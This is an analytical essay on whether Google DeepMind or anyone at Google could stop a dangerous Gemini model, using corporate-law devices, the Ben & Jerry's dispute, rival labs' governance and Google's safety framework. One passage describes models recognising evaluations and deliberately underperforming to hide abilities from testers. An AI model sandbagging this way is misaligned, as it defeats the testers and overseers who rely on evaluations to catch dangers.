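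Suppose an outside trust holds one share in a thousand, and the articles forbid anyone to change the safety rule, or the clause protecting it, without the trust's written consent. Google's side has 99.9% of the votes, far more than the 75% usually needed to change the articles, but still can't delete the rule, because the trust is a member and hasn't agreed. A court could order a change, but Google would need legal grounds to ask for one. The British government holds similar "golden shares" in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems.

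The trust's power comes from its right of consent. An ordinary share would give it 0.1% of the votes, but blocking a change to the articles takes more than 25%.

Google could still use its votes to replace the directors with people who would never use the rule to call a halt. Company Law Club's *Director's removal from office* notes that a company's articles can protect a director who also holds shares from being removed. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), a brother and his two sisters each had 100 shares in a family company, and the articles tripled a director's votes on any motion to remove that director. The sisters voted to remove their brother and lost by 300 votes to 200. The House of Lords upheld the result. In the same way, the articles could give the trust's single share 2,000 votes whenever Google tried to dismiss a director who sat on the safety committee.

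| What the owner might do | If it holds every share | If a trust holds the blocking share |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the safety rule | It can | Only with the trust's consent or a court order |
| Replace the directors | It can | It can, unless the trust has extra votes on removal |
| Move models and staff to another company | It can | It can, unless the articles also protect these |
| Stop paying for research | It can | It can, unless a contract requires payment |

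A careful lawyer would also require the trust's consent before the company could issue shares with special rights, sell its technology or wind itself up. The trustees would need money for lawyers and a right to see test results.

DeepMind is a long way from this. One company holds its only share, so Alphabet could remove any veto in its articles whenever it liked. The bottom half of the table is the larger problem, because other Alphabet companies already employ the researchers and may well own the Gemini models. The trust would therefore need its share in whichever company owns and runs Gemini. Alphabet would resist this much harder than Google would have resisted a blocking share in a small London laboratory in 2014. The founders' proposed global interest company would have had no shareholder.

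### Ben & Jerry's

The closest real test of such protections is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded in 1978 and also used for political campaigning. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement put an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, described the arrangement as perpetual and said "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock". The remark appears in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the brand's charity filed with the independent directors. The brief presents one side's case, and many of its allegations are still in dispute.

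The agreement, an exhibit to a court filing by Cohen (2022), *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, set up a board of eleven: seven independent directors who chose their own successors, two directors named by an outside company, one named by Unilever, and the chief executive. Unilever's American subsidiary held all the shares but promised not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing. The board could block new products, marketing and uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the essential integrity of the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, had the final say on the annual business plan, and could replace the chief executive after consulting the board.

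This was a real veto over a list of subjects, backed by protected board seats, and no public document shows that DeepMind's founders ever got anything as good. Its weakness was a clause near the end of the contract that limited who could sue. Individual directors could go to court over appointments and removals. Two named people, Henry Morgan and Jeff Furman, could sue at Unilever's expense, but only over matters such as jobs, wages, staying in Vermont and a fund for small suppliers. The clause gave no outsider a right to sue over the social mission or the brand. Ben & Jerry's was a party to the contract and could in principle have sued, but Unilever now owned the company. Food Online (2000) reported during the sale that two directors could sue at Unilever's expense if Unilever violated the agreement, which made the protection sound much wider than it was.

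For about two decades it didn't seem to matter. By the directors' account, Ben & Jerry's board prevented the closure of a factory in Vermont and resisted cheaper ingredients. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The next year its parent, Unilever, transferred the business there to its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, without the board's consent. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. Unilever replied that "the deal has already closed". A judge refused to freeze the transfer that August, and the two sides settled in December.

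According to the directors' brief, Unilever promised in the settlement to respect the board's authority. It also agreed to pay $5 million to charities that the board's chair would choose and $20 million to a Palestinian farming group. The ice cream stayed on sale in the West Bank.

Ben & Jerry's directors sued Unilever again in November 2024. They said Unilever had blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza, threatened to dismantle the board, and stopped a post for President Trump's second inauguration because the post named him. They also accused Unilever of forcing out a chief executive who had cooperated with them. Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that Unilever denied censoring the brand and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

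In December 2025, while the case was going on, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept 19.9% of it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The directors say Magnum had told investors that the board's special position would not change. Within ten days of the split, Magnum adopted new rules on who could be a director, including a nine-year limit that counted years already served. This ended the terms of three directors, among them the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by late January six of the eight board members had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

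Magnum argues that it changed the company's bylaws properly and that the directors had simply become ineligible. The directors answer that this amounts to removing them, and that an owner can't cancel a contract by rewriting bylaws. They seem to have the better argument, because the merger agreement has its own definition of an ineligible director. That definition covers only board members who had obstructed or disparaged the sale in 2000, and it includes no term limit, though its drafters could have added one.

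Magnum has a more sympathetic complaint about Mittal's conduct. It describes her as "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), and she is suing both companies for defamation. Whoever is right, an owner that can't remove a director without her colleagues' agreement has a problem if she behaves badly. A laboratory that wanted protected board seats would need a neutral way to deal with directors' misconduct, or its owner would have a good excuse for taking over the board.

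### The ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that the agreement's list of the board's powers was exhaustive and didn't include a right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He acknowledged that giving the board authority over the company was "in tension" with limiting its power to sue (quoted in DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026).

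The censorship claims therefore failed because of who had brought them. On the published accounts, the judge didn't rule that Unilever was entitled to block the statements. The practical result for the board is much the same, since a right that nobody can enforce in court depends on the owner choosing to respect it.

Two claims about missed payments survived in full. So did the directors' challenge to the new eligibility rules, which is consistent with the clause that let individual directors sue over removals. The surviving claims are the ones based on contract terms that named someone to enforce them. If the directors win, they might get their seats back, perhaps years after Magnum removed them.

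Magnum did not wait for that. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the charitable foundation entirely, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). A spokesperson said the appointments gave the company the governance that the merger agreement required, but Cohen said the company had made them improperly. The new directors have worked on civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026), so they may prove stubborn. But the 2000 agreement was supposed to let independent directors choose their own successors.

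Funding has also become a source of pressure. In July the foundation said its operations were at risk without restored funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to paying, according to Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*. The merger agreement let the owner stop the payments after ten years if the foundation's activities ceased to be "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever. This condition gives the owner, which is in a lawsuit with the people it funds, a lot of room to stop paying.

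Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers now ask whether the structure was ever built to last. The contract gave the board twenty years of influence, which is a respectable result and much better than DeepMind's ethics board achieved. But it never gave the board a way to block a decision quickly. Unilever closed the West Bank deal before the directors got to court, and an AI company could launch a model just as fast.

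A blocking share would have helped most in December 2025. Unilever had promised not to remove the directors, but its side still held all the votes, so Magnum could change the bylaws before any dispute over that promise was settled. If any change had required an outside trust's consent, Magnum would have had to persuade the trust or go to court itself, and the directors would have kept their seats in the meantime. A blocking share wouldn't have protected the statements on Gaza, because Unilever blocked them without changing the bylaws. To protect them, the board also needed a right to sue in its own name or direct control of the company's public accounts.

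### Power outside investors' reach

Two of DeepMind's rivals have set up some powers over the company that ordinary investors can't vote to remove. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owned about a quarter of the commercial company but had the right to appoint and remove all of its directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model, even one that meets the company's own release standards. Microsoft had a slightly larger stake than the foundation and no comparable right.

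Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of share that lets it elect a majority of the board. The trust can't halt a model itself. In the test case, it would have to rely on the directors it had already chosen or replace them, which may be too slow for a Thursday launch. OpenAI's committee fits the test case much better on paper, because it has power over releases. Its independence is more doubtful, since at the time of the restructuring every member of the foundation's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board.

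Neither laboratory has a corporate parent, and Microsoft and Alphabet hold only minority stakes in them. Their founders and early directors could also design these protections while they still controlled the companies and investors needed their agreement. At DeepMind, only Alphabet can create the share that would limit its own control.

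## Could DeepMind stop a Gemini model today?

Without such a share, DeepMind could halt a model only through Google's release process. On paper, that process requires approval before a dangerous model can launch, so reviewers with doubts could probably delay a launch for days or even weeks. But Google decides whether to approve the model, and nobody at DeepMind could stop the launch if Pichai heard the objection and decided to go ahead.

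### What the framework requires

The rules are in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. It covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour; and models that speed up AI research or escape human control.

For each kind of risk, Google DeepMind defines at least one "critical capability level", the point at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches the weapons level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The April version also added a lower tier for some risks, the "tracked capability level", which covers significant but not severe harm.

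Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The central tests, which it calls early warning evaluations, measure how close the model is to each level. Testers are supposed to give the model tools and extra computing time, since an attacker might do the same. A later version of the same model gets another full assessment only if lighter checks find a gain in ability large enough to undermine the earlier case for release.

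Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, because a model might cross that level between two assessments. Crossing the alert threshold triggers a closer analysis and a response plan, but not a halt. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in February 2026, but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, and Google released the model with its safeguards active.

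The model in the test case, which gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, has probably passed the alert threshold and reached the critical level. Google then has to build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests and closing accounts. Testers attack the safeguards to see whether they hold, and staff write up the remaining risk. Staff must also produce a safety case, an argument that others can check for why the risk is now acceptable. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has agreed that the risk is acceptable.

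So the framework does require a conditional stop. The launch is on hold by default until somebody approves it, which is the more cautious of the two voting rules the nine-seat board could have used.

The stop applies mainly to releases outside Google. If the danger is misuse, Google can keep training the model and let its own staff use it before the safeguards are judged adequate, provided it considers the model files secure enough. For models that might speed up AI research or escape control, risky internal uses must also wait for approval, but training can continue. Small private releases, for example to a few trusted testers, can go ahead without the full assessment if the approving body accepts the risk.

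Most disputes would probably be about the word "acceptable". Managers would likely argue that the new filters catch nearly everything, or that a rival already sells something just as dangerous; few would deny that a model had helped a tester plan an attack. The framework allows the argument about rivals, since a launch adds little risk if similar models with weaker safeguards are already on the market. That reasoning is sensible for one company considered alone, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

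In *Google DeepMind's Ayoub says companies can fence AI in, like banks did*, Constantin (2026) reports that Kareem Ayoub, DeepMind's vice president of AI technical strategy, described a firmer kind of rule in September. Ayoub said that banks in the late 1980s and early 1990s couldn't fully govern their trading algorithms but could put a "deterministic governance perimeter" around them. He called the framework part of the answer for AI. A bank's trading limit blocks an oversized trade whatever the trader thinks of it, but the framework leaves more to judgment. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis, and it wants safeguards to balance safety with innovation. Nobody yet knows how to write a numerical limit on help with pathogens, so some judgment is unavoidable, but outsiders can't tell whose judgment it is.

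### Who approves a launch

The framework's section on governance is one short paragraph. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but names no council, office or person. The February 2025 version gave examples of the bodies that would approve a response plan, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the new version, considers it an improvement overall but calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside.

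The missing names matter to the test case because the approving body could be made up of safety researchers who would resign before passing a bad model, or of executives with a product to ship.

A refusal would not be final, whoever made it, because escalation procedures exist to move disputed decisions upwards. Kavukcuoglu runs Gemini's development and reports directly to Pichai, and Nolan says his appointment removed a layer between the laboratory and its parent company. Since their transfer, the testers have reported to separate managers in global affairs. A disagreement between testers and developers would therefore reach Pichai fairly quickly, unless one side gave way first.

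Pichai reports to Alphabet's board. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten nominees, of whom seven are independent and the other three are Page, Brin and Pichai. In October 2025 the board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee, made up entirely of independent directors, to help it oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. This role falls well short of approving models. The directors could order Pichai to delay a model, or dismiss him, but they would have to learn of the danger in time, and their regular meetings are quarterly.

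Page and Brin can choose Alphabet's whole board if they vote together. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each and made up about 58.83% of the voting power in June 2026, according to an Alphabet prospectus. Page and Brin own most of them. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI, puts the two founders' combined share of the votes at 52%. Directors stand for election every year and need a majority of the voting power present or represented at the meeting, and shareholders can remove them with or without cause.

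Boardroom Alpha lists ten shareholder proposals on Alphabet's June ballot, including one on the board's oversight of AI. The directors recommended voting against all ten, and all failed. The founders can defeat such a proposal even if every other shareholder votes for it.

Brin also works on Gemini, so he would understand an alarming test result much faster than most shareholders would. But it also means that one of the two people at the top of the chain is helping to build the product that a halt would delay.

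### Five conditions for a halt

To stop a model and keep it stopped, a person has to know about the danger, have the authority to stop the launch, control the computers and model files, be secure enough in their job to keep it after the decision, and have a way to enforce that decision. No one in Google's current structure clearly meets all five conditions.

| | Testers | Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu | Pichai | Page and Brin together |
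|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows of the danger | First to know | If someone tells him | Very likely | If the dispute reaches him | Brin perhaps, Page less likely |
| Authority to stop | At most, can withhold approval | None known | Yes, until Pichai objects | Yes | Through the board |
| Computers and files | No | No | Day to day | Yes | Only through others |
| Security in office | Weak | Weak, but costly to dismiss | Depends on Pichai | Depends on the board | Strong |
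| Enforcement | Warn officials | Resign publicly | Give orders, until overruled | Give orders | Replace directors |

The testers see the result first but have the least power to act on it, and it may never reach the founders, who could settle the matter.

Even the testers may not know everything a model can do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the company's newest flagship model, has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and hides its abilities. If a model did this in a biology test, the laboratory would miss the danger, so no dispute over it would arise.

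DeepMind's staff would struggle to stop a model by locking its files or cutting off access until managers listened, because good security prevents this. For some dangerous models, Google DeepMind recommends insider-risk teams and background checks, and at higher levels, measures to stop any one person from accessing the files alone. These precautions protect the model from thieves and spies, but they would also hinder a researcher acting out of conscience.

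Control weakens after a launch, and how much depends on how Google releases the model. Google can switch off a model that runs on its own servers within hours. It can't recall the Gemma models, which it publishes for anyone to download, and a copy inside a customer's closed network would be nearly as hard to recover. The framework lets Google publish a model's files with less than the recommended security if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. A halt would have to come before such a release to have much effect.

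Enforcement is probably the largest gap. If Kavukcuoglu approved a launch before the proper body had accepted the risk, an employee could complain internally or warn a regulator, but would have no contract to sue under. A better safeguard would be a technical lock that kept any new Gemini model from serving the public until two named people, one of them from Google's safety staff, had entered their approval. Pichai could still order the lock removed, but many engineers would know he had done so.

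### Where the laboratory and its owner would disagree

Two honest people can read the same test result, agree on the odds and still come into conflict, because one of them takes into account harm that the other won't bear.

Let *p* be the chance that a launch causes a disaster, *L* the total harm if it does, and *K* the part of that harm that falls on the owner through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Let *D* be the cost of a delay, and suppose the delay removes the danger. A laboratory that counts everyone's losses delays the launch when *pL* exceeds *D*, but an owner that counts only its own losses delays it only when *pK* exceeds *D*.

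Suppose, for illustration, that a delay would cost $500 million and a disaster would do $100 billion of harm, $10 billion of it to Google. If DeepMind counts all the harm, it would want to stop the model when the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, since 0.5% of $100 billion is $500 million. If Google counts only its own losses, it would want to stop only above 5%, so the two would disagree when the chance is between 0.5% and 5%.

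| Chance of disaster | Expected total harm | Expected loss to Google | Laboratory | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $200 million | $20 million | Launch | Launch |
| 2% | $2 billion | $200 million | Stop | Launch |
| 8% | $8 billion | $800 million | Stop | Stop |

At a 2% risk, launching is worthwhile for Google but not for the world. More testing would resolve the disagreement only if it moved the estimate out of the disputed range. Google's threshold is ten times DeepMind's because the total harm is ten times Google's share of it. This ratio stays the same whatever the delay costs, but a costlier delay raises both thresholds. If a race with OpenAI made the delay cost $2 billion, Google and DeepMind would disagree at any estimate from 2% to 20%.

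By the same arithmetic, a fixed penalty for each launch over the laboratory's halt would have to be roughly $450 million to lower Google's threshold to 0.5%, because Google's expected share of the harm at that point is only $50 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would lower the threshold from 5% to 4.99%.

This calculation leaves out several complications, some of which favour Google. It counts delay as a loss only to Google, but patients or businesses might also lose out if a useful system arrives late, and a laboratory that counts everyone's losses should include theirs. It also leaves out competing models. If a competitor's model already offers attackers 90% of the same help, Google's launch adds only a tenth of the harm. At a 2% chance, the expected harm then falls from $2 billion to $200 million, and the laboratory, like Google, should choose to launch.

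Other omissions have the opposite effect. Google's losses can't exceed what Alphabet is worth, however bad the disaster, and managers whose careers depend on shipping may apply a higher threshold than even Google's interests justify.

The model's largest omission is probably disagreement about *p*. No test produces a figure like 2%. A tester might estimate 3% and a product manager 0.3%, each with respectable reasons, and their disagreement would look technical even if financial interests were driving it. The laboratory also may not count everyone's losses, and its researchers' shares may bring their threshold closer to Google's than the model assumes. The model also allows only two choices, although a company can release a system to some people and not others.

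### What Google has done so far

In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature, because it was producing historically inaccurate pictures. Hassabis expected the feature back within weeks, but it didn't return until late August. The pause shows that Google can stop part of a product quickly and tolerate a long delay. But the pictures had already embarrassed the company publicly, so nearly all of the harm was falling on Google. *K* was therefore close to *L* in the model above, and the owner and the laboratory had no reason to disagree.

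Google's safety reporting has been less reassuring, at least until recently. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the usual safety document. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a six-page card in April, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

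The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Google described the model as a preview, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed report once the series became generally available. Bankston also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only "once per model family", because versions adapted for work such as coding or cybersecurity can behave quite differently from the original.

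In August 2025, 60 British legislators signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its international safety commitments with the launch. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and TIME reported it. Google said it was meeting those commitments.

The critics had the stronger argument, because a safety report is most useful to outsiders before or when the public gets a model, whatever the company calls that stage. But a late report doesn't show that Google skipped the tests, let alone that anyone at DeepMind wanted to stop the launch. By July, Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven companies, rated Google's published detail on biological and chemical risks as moderate and Anthropic's as high. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published none.

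Google handled Gemini 4 Argon much better. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google planned to give it first to vetted cybersecurity defenders, without the usual restrictions on cyber tasks, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. Kavukcuoglu opened it to the public on 13 October. The model card in Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, and a post on the model's safety by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, have the same date.

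The safety report for Argon is more than 90 pages long, compared with six for the April 2025 model card. It includes independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks, and covers how well the safeguards resist attack and whether the model could escape control. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it.

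The staged release is also the nearest public example of how a dispute might end in compromise. It gave defenders about two weeks to find and fix flaws before the public, including attackers, could use the model. Testers who found a biological danger shortly before a launch might get a restricted release like this more easily than a complete halt. It would work less well for biological dangers, though, because nobody can fix weaknesses in the human immune system within days, as companies can with software.

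There is no publicly known case of DeepMind asking for a halt and Google refusing. The engineers who spoke to Nolan in August complained about missed deadlines, 60-hour weeks and defence contracts, but they didn't describe Google forcing the release of a model over a safety objection. Turner, who left in protest, said the reason was a contract.

The absence of public reports that Google refused a halt is weak evidence that it never did. Few people would know about a refusal, and they would have signed strict confidentiality terms. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 20% chance that Google had at some point refused a halt, and a 30% chance that a refusal would have become public by now. Hearing nothing should then lower the 20% to about 15%. Silence would be much better evidence if Google published a yearly count of the launches its reviewers had delayed and the objections its executives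 had overruled.

Outsiders can't recognise a successful halt either. Google's list of model cards, which includes entries up to November, has one for Gemini 4 Argon but none for the overdue Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google may have dropped the model because it had fallen behind, but the public record might look the same if a safety reviewer had blocked it.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two of Google's rivals paused some of their work on frontier models in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI in September and Anthropic in November. These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But in both cases the company's own leaders made the decision. They already controlled the staff, the computers and the release, and did not have to persuade an owner that wanted to continue. Pichai could order a similar pause at Google, and he would meet four of the five conditions as soon as someone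 told him about the danger. The fifth, his security in office, would depend on the board and the founders.

DeepMind's researchers would find it harder to pause training than to delay a launch, because Google's rules mostly don't restrict training. Under the framework, a model that had reached the critical level for biological weapons could stay in training for months while staff worked on its safeguards, as long as Google considered its files secure. If the researchers thought the training itself had become dangerous, they would have no rule to cite and would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai to stop it.
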